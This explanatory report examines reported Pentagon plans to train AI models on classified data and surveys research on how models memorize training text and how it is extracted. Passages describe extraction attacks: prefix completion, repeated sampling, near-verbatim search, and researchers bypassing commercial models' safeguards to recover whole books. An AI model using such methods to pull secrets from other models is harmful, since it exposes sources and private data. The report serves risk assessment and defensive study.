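# Security and Leakage Risks of Training AI Models on Classified Intelligence

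## The Pentagon's plan and how training differs from retrieval

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Companies train them on enormous amounts of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all use such models. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) uses them for office work, intelligence analysis and military planning, some of which involves classified information. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American.

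According to the public record, models on classified networks have so far processed secret documents without being trained on them. Software gives the model a document, and the model produces a summary or an answer without being changed. Training on classified data would change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so the model could retain the contents of a secret report. The government's rules for protecting secrets mostly cover documents and who may open them, but nobody can read a model's weights to see which reports it was trained on.

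### The March 2026 report

On 17 March 2026, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. His source was an unnamed US defense official. The Pentagon did not comment.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarize the arrangement O'Donnell described. A copy of a company's model would be trained on the classified data in a data center accredited for classified government projects. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the appropriate security clearance.

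The official also said that before using classified material, the department intended to test how well models perform with unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. This would be a modest step because the military already had some experience with it. According to The Decoder, the military's previous contracts covered older computer-vision models (programs that recognize objects in images) and commercially available data. Pirate Wires, in an account of the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, also says the department fine-tunes its AI on data it obtains commercially.

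O'Donnell, not the Pentagon, wrote that training could embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models. He also called the plan the first known indication that makers of large language models might train directly on classified data. Models were already used in classified settings, for instance to analyze targets in Iran, but they answered questions there without being trained on the material they processed. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could give people information above their clearance. Engadget guessed, based on the companies' recent dealings with the government, that OpenAI and xAI would take part and that Anthropic might not.

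The public evidence for this plan therefore comes from one unnamed official and one reporter, whose account later coverage repeats. The plan fits the department's stated direction, since Air University reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded in January that data from the department's intelligence assets also be open to AI work. But "discussing plans" does not mean the department has a budget, a contract or a running data center for the work.

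### Levels, clearances and compartments

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret, or Top Secret, depending on whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage, or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A clearance lets a person see information up to one of those levels, but only if they also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. Some material also belongs to a compartment, which is open only to people specifically admitted to it. Two officers with Top Secret clearances may therefore have access to almost none of the same files.

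The Pentagon grades its computing environments on a separate scale of impact levels. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Impact Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information (sensitive, but not secret), Impact Level 6 is for classified data, and Impact Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive material. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) puts the upper limit of Level 6 at Secret. An impact level determines what data a network may hold, but not which of its users may see each document. Training and retrieval differ in how they handle access to individual documents.

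### One report, followed through each route

In an invented example, an American listening post records a phone call on 3 May in which a port engineer mentions that six coastal missile launchers are in Warehouse 14 at the port of Dravik. An analyst writes a two-page report on the call. The location of the launchers is Secret. The fact that the United States can hear the engineer's phone is Top Secret and belongs to a compartment with forty members. Each paragraph of the report carries its own marking, and the whole report takes the highest one.

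Under retrieval, the report goes into a document store. Indexing software splits it into passages and computes an embedding for each one, which is a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When an analyst later types, "Where are the coastal launchers?", the software computes an embedding for the question and ranks the stored passages by similarity to it, usually using the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It removes passages the analyst doesn't have permission to open and adds the highest-ranked of the rest to the model's input. The model uses this text to write its answer, and its weights do not change.

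The military already works this way on its unclassified systems. GenAI.mil, the AI platform that the department opened to its whole workforce in December 2025, runs at Impact Level 5, and the War Department lists retrieval among the features of its version of Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT added to the platform in the summer of 2026 keeps users' data within its own environment and does not train on them. Less is known publicly about how the classified systems handle documents, but The Decoder's description of models that read without learning suggests the same design.

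Training works on the weights. A training program runs the text of the report through the model and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the word that really came next. Suppose the text so far is "six launchers are in Warehouse" and the model gives the true continuation, "14", a probability *p* of 0.001. The program scores the error as a loss, L = −ln *p*, which here comes to about 6.9. For every weight *w* it then calculates how L would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

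*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

The step size η is a small number that the engineers choose. After enough passes over the report, *p* might be 0.6 and the loss about 0.5, though these figures are illustrative and many documents leave a far weaker trace. The model still contains no file called "Dravik", but a user who types the first half of that sentence will now get the number of the warehouse more often than not.

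A company that builds a model from scratch runs this procedure over trillions of words, of which the Dravik report would be a tiny fraction. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on a finished model with a much smaller and more specialized collection, so any one document makes up a larger share of the training data. O'Donnell described pairing a copy of an existing model with classified data, which sounds like fine-tuning. But nobody has published the method, and it may not have been settled when he wrote.

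Engineers can also fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, by training an adapter. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, training leaves the large table of weights W in each chosen layer unchanged and adjusts two thin tables, B and A. The model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. The adapter is a separate file that engineers can attach for one group of users and leave off for another. Without it, the model is the same one the company delivered.

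| Route | What changes in the model | Where the Dravik report, or a trace of it, remains | What certain removal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Nothing | The original file, the passages and embeddings in the index, conversation logs, any answers that analysts saved | Erasing those files |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Potentially every weight | The training collection, snapshots of the weights from during training, the finished weights on every server that runs them | Erasing all of these and training again from the original model without the report |
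| Adapter | Only the added tables | The training collection, the adapter file and its snapshots, and any model into which engineers have merged the adapter | Erasing all of these; the original model survives intact |

Retrieval and fine-tuning differ in when someone can check permissions. With retrieval, a program outside the model can check them at every question. It can give an analyst with a Secret clearance the paragraph about Warehouse 14 and withhold the one about the engineer's phone, provided that someone marked the paragraphs correctly and the software respects the marks. With fine-tuning, someone has to decide who may see the material before training begins, because everyone who can use the model queries the same weights, and the documents' markings do not carry over to the weights. The department could regain some control by training an adapter and limiting who can use it, but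 only for the collection as a whole, because a single adapter would still mix the information about the warehouse with the information about the phone tap.

### The agreements for classified networks

When O'Donnell's article appeared, the Pentagon was replacing its main supplier of classified AI. In July 2025 it had signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Of those companies' models, only Anthropic's Claude ran on classified networks, where Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, had built it into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine intelligence and direct operations. Fortune (2026) describes a small industry, worth perhaps $2 billion by one founder's estimate, that lets agencies use commercial models without exposing the wrong information.

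The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down early in 2026. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". In February the government designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February.

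A wider set of agreements followed on 1 May. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, and AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) both give seven. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the morning's press release named seven companies and that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later.

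The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and "lawful operational use", and the release does not mention training. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts that day, and DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had authorization to run on the classified networks. The department announced permission to run models alongside classified information. Training would also require that permission, but the announcement is not evidence of training.

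Two companies on the list, Nvidia and Reflection, make open models, whose weights anyone can download. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the use of open-source models a new effort for the department. With an open model, the Pentagon could in principle do the training itself, which would largely remove the question of which company employees get to see the data. No official has publicly connected the use of open models to the training plan.

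Removing Claude took most of the year. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, about two months behind schedule because so many systems contained Claude, according to a BBC report (relayed by 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). A federal judge in California found in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September, in a separate case under a different rule, an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared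 that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

The episode shows how training would have made changing suppliers harder. A document store works with any model, so a department that relies on retrieval can replace Claude with ChatGPT without moving its files. Had the military fine-tuned Claude on classified reports, the new model would have needed the same training, and someone would have had to guard or destroy the old weights. Michael now wants several suppliers at once because, he says, the leading model changes from month to month. Under that policy, training could put the same secrets into several companies' models and then into each successor.

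### The "Mission Models" clause and the state of the plan

The most suggestive documents to surface since March are contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), published on 8 September, concerns a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. The deliverables include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The papers define Mission Models as OpenAI models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely refuse requests.

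Whether anyone agreed to that wording is in dispute. OpenAI says that the document is an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that called the document "not the final version". A separate paper, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out.

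Even on the reading least favorable to OpenAI, the clause does not prove that anyone planned to train on classified material. "Refinement" may well mean fine-tuning, but the released text does not specify any data, and a company can make a model refuse less often by fine-tuning it on made-up requests and answers that contain nothing classified. The heading in the February agreement supports only the narrower conclusion that the two sides had models for national security work in mind and expected to keep adjusting them.

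The rest of the release suggests the same thing. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages in which all four companies' 2025 contracts anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields that include intelligence analysis. The contracts allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark is a set of test questions, which a company can use to evaluate a model without training on them. The February agreement also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands and help staff use the system. That is closer contact than the rare access O'Donnell's article described, although an engineer could install software at a command without seeing the intelligence it processes.

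As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun, or that the preliminary test on unclassified data took place. The "military-tuned" models in Vincent's September article are those on GenAI.mil, which holds no classified information. Confirmation may be harder to get now than it was in March. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and has since cut its public list of leaders to two names. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's spokespeople would not say who now runs the Maven program.

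## How training stores documents in a model's weights

The training step that raised the probability of "14" after "six launchers are in Warehouse" works on the rest of the Dravik report too. More exactly, it works on tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text. The loss for a whole document is the sum of the losses at its tokens:

L = −Σ ln *p*(token *t* | the tokens before it)

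The program averages this over a batch of examples, often 32 to 1,024, adjusts the weights once, and takes the next batch. One run through the whole collection is called a pass, and fine-tuning often involves several.

Some tokens change a model's weights much more than others, because training pushes hardest on the tokens the model can't yet predict. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the true next token a probability of *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. If the true token is "of" and the model already gives it a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.05. At a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999, about twenty times as strong.

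A model can predict most of the Dravik report from patterns of English and military reporting that the report shares with thousands of other documents. But if nothing earlier in the text hints at the digits of an eight-digit grid reference, a model that has not memorized them can do no better than give each one a probability of 0.1. The loss is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit and 26.6 bits for the whole reference, where one bit is one halving of the possibilities. The port's location is public, so geography might help with the leading digits. But no rule predicts the last few, which identify the warehouse, so training can lower the loss on them only by recording those digits in the weights. The same is true of an agent's name or a phone number.

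Even a very small model can memorize text from its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 weights on it. The model was far too small to store the news articles word for word, but it completed the number when given the sentence as far as "078-". This happened without overtraining. The researchers stopped at the point where the model did best on text outside the training set, and in related tests memorization began well before that point.

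### Measuring a planted secret

That experiment gives a yes or a no, and a model can store part of a secret without ever printing it. Carlini and colleagues therefore devised a finer measure, which they called exposure. A tester plants a random secret in the training data, trains the model, and then computes the probability the model gives to every candidate that could have stood in the secret's place. The exposure depends on where the true one ranks:

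exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

In their example, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked the planted number first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, which would still cut the guesses needed from a billion to a thousand. A number that was not in the training data scores about 1 bit on average. The model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit.

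An ordinary user might not find the secret even if it has a high rank. After "The random number is", this model's most probable next digit was 0, although the planted number starts with 2. Someone who knew the first few digits, or who could compare the probabilities of many candidates, would have had a much better chance of finding the number.

*Secrets Everywhere* (2026) also applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, and movement data is closer than prose to what a surveillance file contains. Comparison with unseen material matters as much for real text as for planted numbers. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted a model of 32 billion weights with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next ten tokens of passages it had not been trained on about 24 percent as often as those of passages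 it had, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. Intelligence reports are full of stock phrases, so a tester who counted every reproduced phrase as a leak would overstate the problem.

### Model size, repetition and context

The classic figures on what drives memorization are nearly five years old and come from models that are small by current standards. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

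Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of training passages a model completed by 19 percentage points. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count, and those that occurred only once were rarely extracted. Longer prompts also helped, with the largest model completing 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately oversampled repeated text. For the training data as a whole, they could say only that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent.

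Later work has kept these three factors but made repetition a less reliable guide. *Hubble* (2025), a study of models trained with and without planted text, found that memorization depends on how frequent a secret is relative to the size of the whole collection. A model memorizes a password that appears once in a small collection better than the same password in a large one, which makes fine-tuning on a small classified collection riskier.

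Larger models also need to see a text fewer times to memorize it. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of zeros and ones, so that knowledge of language could not help. The more strings a model had already stored, the faster it stored new ones, and the largest single-layer models stored some strings after seeing them once. Although these were laboratory models with at most tens of millions of weights, the result weakens the old assurance that text seen only once is safe.

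How strongly a model memorizes a secret also depends on how often other secrets appear in the training data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in the data used to fine-tune a model of 20 billion weights to sort bank customers' questions. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every planted code appeared four times, and 13.3 bits, the maximum, when other codes in the same run appeared more often. The speed-up that Nguyen and colleagues found may partly explain this, though neither group tested the connection.

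Any rule about when in training to use the most sensitive reports would have to account for the step-size schedule. *Hubble* recommends putting sensitive text early, because models can forget text that isn't repeated later. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same pattern with a constant step size, with median exposure rising from 3.7 bits for codes in the first fifth of training to 13.3 for those in the last. But many engineers shrink the step size during training, and under that schedule the order reversed, with 8.8 bits for early codes and 1.3 for late ones.

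### How much a model can hold

An upper limit on memorization would help anyone deciding how to classify a set of weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated one by training models on random sequences. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. Because one sequence gives no information about another, a model that can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits must have stored the difference.

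The researchers trained small models with 100,000 to 20 million weights for a million steps on increasingly large sets of such sequences. The amount of information stored rose with the size of the set until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with one billion weights could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, which is enough for about 135 million eight-digit grid references. This figure is extrapolated from much smaller models, and other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 in a test modeled on that of Morris and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues report 0.5 to 1. The result evidently depends on the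 kind of data, the length of training and what the tester counts as stored. Across these estimates, the billion-weight model would hold about 60 to 450 megabytes.

Ten thousand two-page reports come to perhaps 60 million characters. A good language model can compress English to around one bit per character, so the reports would take up about 7.5 megabytes. Even at the low end of the capacity estimates, a billion-weight model would have room for all of them. When a company trains a model from scratch, however, the training text far exceeds the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that once a model reaches capacity, general patterns displace the details of individual documents.

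The figure of 3.6 bits does not apply directly to adapters. An adapter acts only through the unchanged original network, and it must first undo that network's predictions. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the noise experiment with adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when they trained every weight of the same small model.

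How much the adapters stored depended heavily on where they were placed. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as equally large ones on the attention layers, and in one pretrained model more than four times as much. This fits a test by Nguyen and colleagues, who trained a model until it had forgotten one set of strings. Restoring only its old feed-forward weights brought back some of those strings.

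Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights of its own and could hold at least 10 megabytes. This too is an extrapolation, because they measured no model above 1.5 billion weights. If the estimate is right, an adapter could hold all ten thousand reports and still fit on a memory stick.

### Fine-tuning on a small collection

Ordinary fine-tuning causes a model to memorize far less than its capacity allows. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million short passages of each of six kinds of text, in a single pass. They then supplied 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the rate ranged from 0.015 percent of passages from general web pages (about one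 in 6,700) to 4.6 percent of passages from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron (about one in 22). Across models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the rate by 2.5 to 7, depending on the text.

The Enron emails are probably the public dataset most similar to an intelligence archive, because they are internal correspondence about named people and contain a lot of recurring boilerplate. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorization in email to duplicated and templated text. A model fine-tuned on intelligence reports might likewise retain mostly headers and standard warnings. That would be less harmful than retaining information about sources, although a distribution list can itself be sensitive.

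Military fine-tuning would more likely use a smaller collection and several passes over it. The evidence on adapters in that case looks contradictory. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained models for ten passes over scientific papers, with some texts repeated up to 20 times within the collection. They then generated open-ended text from the models and checked it with plagiarism-detection software. When they trained all the weights, more than half of the output at the highest level of repetition paraphrased the training data. The rate stayed near zero when they used adapters.

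Tan and colleagues got a much less reassuring result. They planted random eight-digit identifiers, each carrying 26.4 bits of information, in a set of 2,000 questions and answers about fictitious personnel. They trained a small adapter on the set for three passes, then computed the probability of each identifier as the answer to its question.

| Times the identifier appears in the collection | Bits stored, on average | Bits missing | Chance of a correct answer |
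|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 21.9 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 7.5 | about 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 2.6 | about 1 in 6 |

(The last column follows from the one before it: 7.5 missing bits mean a chance of 1 in 2^7.5.)

The two studies' results probably differ because Wang and Li attached their adapters only to attention layers, where adapters store the least, and checked only whether the models copied anything unprompted. Tan and colleagues adapted all the main layers and asked directly for each secret. Their method better shows what a determined user could learn, so it would be rash to treat adapters as a safeguard based on Wang and Li's results.

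The kind of training may matter more than the number of weights. In supervised fine-tuning, each example has an input and a target answer, and the program computes the loss only on the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared two versions. When the secret code appeared in both the input and the target, the model learned to copy it from the input. In tests with the code hidden from the input, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances in training. When the code appeared only in the target, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits after 16 appearances.

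This suggests that training a model to summarize the Dravik report, with the report in the input, would mostly teach it to summarize. Training it to answer "Where are the coastal launchers?" with no report attached would force it to store the answer, the warehouse, in its weights. Training on the plain text of reports is closer to the second case, because the model learns to predict every token, and it has to draw on its weights to predict a fact the first time a document mentions it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's own successful attempts, stored none of the secrets in Tan and colleagues' test, because the model almost never produced one to reward. The Pentagon could therefore teach a model many skills on classified material while storing rather little of it. But if the Pentagon wants the model to know what the reports contain, the training has to store that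 information.

### Sources and places that recur

These experiments only partly reproduce the repetition in intelligence files. If the port engineer's phone proves to be a good source and appears in forty reports over a year, three training passes would present his name 120 times. The most frequent identifiers in Tan and colleagues' table appeared 48 times. An agency's most productive source, which it has most reason to protect, would thus leave the strongest trace in the weights, while a launcher site mentioned in one report might leave almost none.

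Removing duplicate documents would not change this, since the forty reports are all different. Their differences also make the prediction less certain, because planted-secret tests usually repeat the same record word for word, while the engineer's name would appear in forty different sentences. That variation might weaken the name's association with any one sentence, or it might allow more kinds of questions to elicit it. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work that linked the memorization of emails to overlapping word sequences, so partial repetition seems to contribute to memorization.

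None of these measurements comes from a classified model. The mechanism should work the same way on classified text, because the training loss depends on the tokens and not on whether the text is classified. The rates may differ, because the fine-tuning experiments used models of at most 32 billion weights and the strongest commercial models are probably much larger. Every study that varied model size under full training found more memorization in larger models, so the public figures are more likely to understate the risk than to exaggerate it.

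## How training data is recovered from a finished model

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model may have stored the port engineer's name and still not print it for most people who ask. Whether it prints the name depends largely on what the person asking already knows and how much of the model's computation they can see.

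### Accident, probing and possession of the weights

A model can leak training data to someone who isn't trying to extract it. Suppose an analyst asks for a background note on the port of Dravik, and the model finishes a sentence about coastal defenses with the number of the warehouse. The analyst sees only a fluent answer and may not realize that the number came from a secret report. If the analyst then pasted the note into an unclassified email, that would cause an accidental spillage.

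Someone who probes deliberately sees the same kind of answer, but can ask the question a thousand times, supply fragments of a report and try to bypass the model's refusals. Some interfaces also return the probability of each token, which makes training data much easier to recover. Someone who holds the weights, whether a thief or one of the Pentagon's own testers, can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text without waiting for the model to write it, compare the model with earlier versions, or train it to stop refusing. A thief who does this on a private computer leaves no log.

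The best evidence on accidental reproduction comes from Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024). In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, they gave 3,696 ordinary writing requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, then searched ten terabytes of web pages for text matching the answers. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 percent of the generated text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online word for word. Fifty characters is less than a line of print, and many of these strings were stock phrases. Only about 2.5 percent of answers contained a copied string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000.

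Stock phrases don't explain all of the copying. When Aerni and colleagues requested news articles, the models copied almost twice as much about events from before their training data ended as about later ones. The models also copied at least three times as much in factual writing as in fiction, and an intelligence analyst would mostly request factual writing. These rates come from old models and public text, so they are a poor guide to a model trained on classified intelligence.

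### Completing a known passage

In the standard extraction test, which Borkar and colleagues used, the model gets 50 tokens of a known passage and must produce the next 50 exactly. In the most common version, the model picks its most probable token at every step, so each passage has a single yes-or-no result. Fifty tokens is roughly 37 words, long enough that a model is very unlikely to match them all by coincidence.

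The Pentagon could run this test on every report it might train on, because it has them all. A foreign service that has never seen the Dravik report doesn't have the first 50 tokens the test requires, so a high score overstates what that service could get by querying the model.

Knowing how a passage begins can make it much easier to extract. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tried to extract 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 continuations, and kept the most probable one. It matched the original exactly for 39 to 51 percent of the passages, depending on how they generated the candidates. These passages came from a benchmark built for comparing extraction methods. The rate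 for ordinary documents is far lower, which is consistent with the finding that models rarely reproduce text they have seen only once.

*Hubble* tested how much an attacker's prior knowledge matters. The researchers planted biographies with details such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. When they put most of a biography in the prompt, a model with 8 billion weights supplied the missing detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy if the biography had appeared 16 times in training. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name. A cleared employee who has read the Secret paragraph of a report therefore has a better chance than a stranger of extracting the compartmented paragraph. The target country's own security service has a similar advantage because it knows who works at its port.

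In one version of the same study, the researchers planted reworded biographies instead of exact copies. At high repetition counts, the larger model answered name-only questions more accurately when trained on the reworded biographies than when trained on exact copies. A model may therefore be easier to query about the engineer if it was trained on the forty differently worded reports than if it was trained on one report copied forty times.

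### Many tries and near misses

The one-answer test can miss text that a model produces often. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model with 13 billion weights gave the true next 50 tokens a probability of 0.143, so about one try in seven would produce them. Another continuation was slightly more probable, so the one-answer test recorded a failure.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaced the yes or no with a probability. Let *p* be the chance that one try produces the passage. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

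1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a single try has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in a hundred tries, 63 percent in a thousand, and 95 percent in three thousand. Software can easily send a thousand questions, although a thousand versions of one question would stand out in a log.

The formula gives the chance that the passage appears, not the chance that the attacker recognizes it. An attacker without the report would face a thousand answers, many plausible but wrong. Al Sahili and colleagues tried more than half a dozen methods of picking the true continuation out of a set of candidates, and the best did slightly better than choosing the most probable candidate.

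Exact matching also misses passages that the model reproduces with a comma moved or a word changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of continuations that differ from the original by at most five tokens. There are far too many of these to check one by one, and a reliable estimate from random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The paper's method searches only among the most probable continuations, which gives a lower bound on the risk for about as much computation as 20 samples. The tester needs access to the model's token probabilities.

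They applied it to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of a model with 32 billion weights:

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single most probable answer matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The chance of a match on each try is at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest one did. The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 passages written after the model's training ended. Tests that require an exact match also miss more passages as models grow. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small differences added 76 passages with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights and 1,606 with one of 70 billion.

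Near misses need careful scoring when the text is an intelligence report. A passage with only a changed comma could still expose a source. But the five wrong tokens could also be the digits of a grid reference, and the passage would then count as extracted even though it gave the wrong location. An agency testing its own model would need to score names or coordinates separately from the surrounding prose.

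### Books from commercial models

All of these tests give the tester more control than a customer of a commercial chatbot has. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had only a customer's access, without weights or token probabilities. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model a few opening words from a book, asked it to continue and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers counted text as recovered only if it matched the book almost exactly for at least 100 words.

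The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were the most striking:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Claude also produced nearly all of three other books. But most experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that earlier work found another model had heavily memorized. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

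GPT-4.1's low score came partly from refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers point out that this doesn't show the rest of the book is missing from its weights. Refusals would protect a military model less if its makers had trained it to refuse rarely, as the disputed "Mission Models" clause described.

The scoring was also stricter than a spy's would be. GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote scenes with the right characters and much the same events in different words. That score is reasonable in a study of verbatim copying, but a model that reworded every sentence of the Dravik report and still named Warehouse 14 would reveal the secret.

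### What the model would have written anyway

A model's output may match a secret document for reasons other than memorization. The simplest is that the prompt contains the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, and it repeated passages it hadn't been trained on as readily as ones from its training data. They also reproduced a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made years after the model's training ended.

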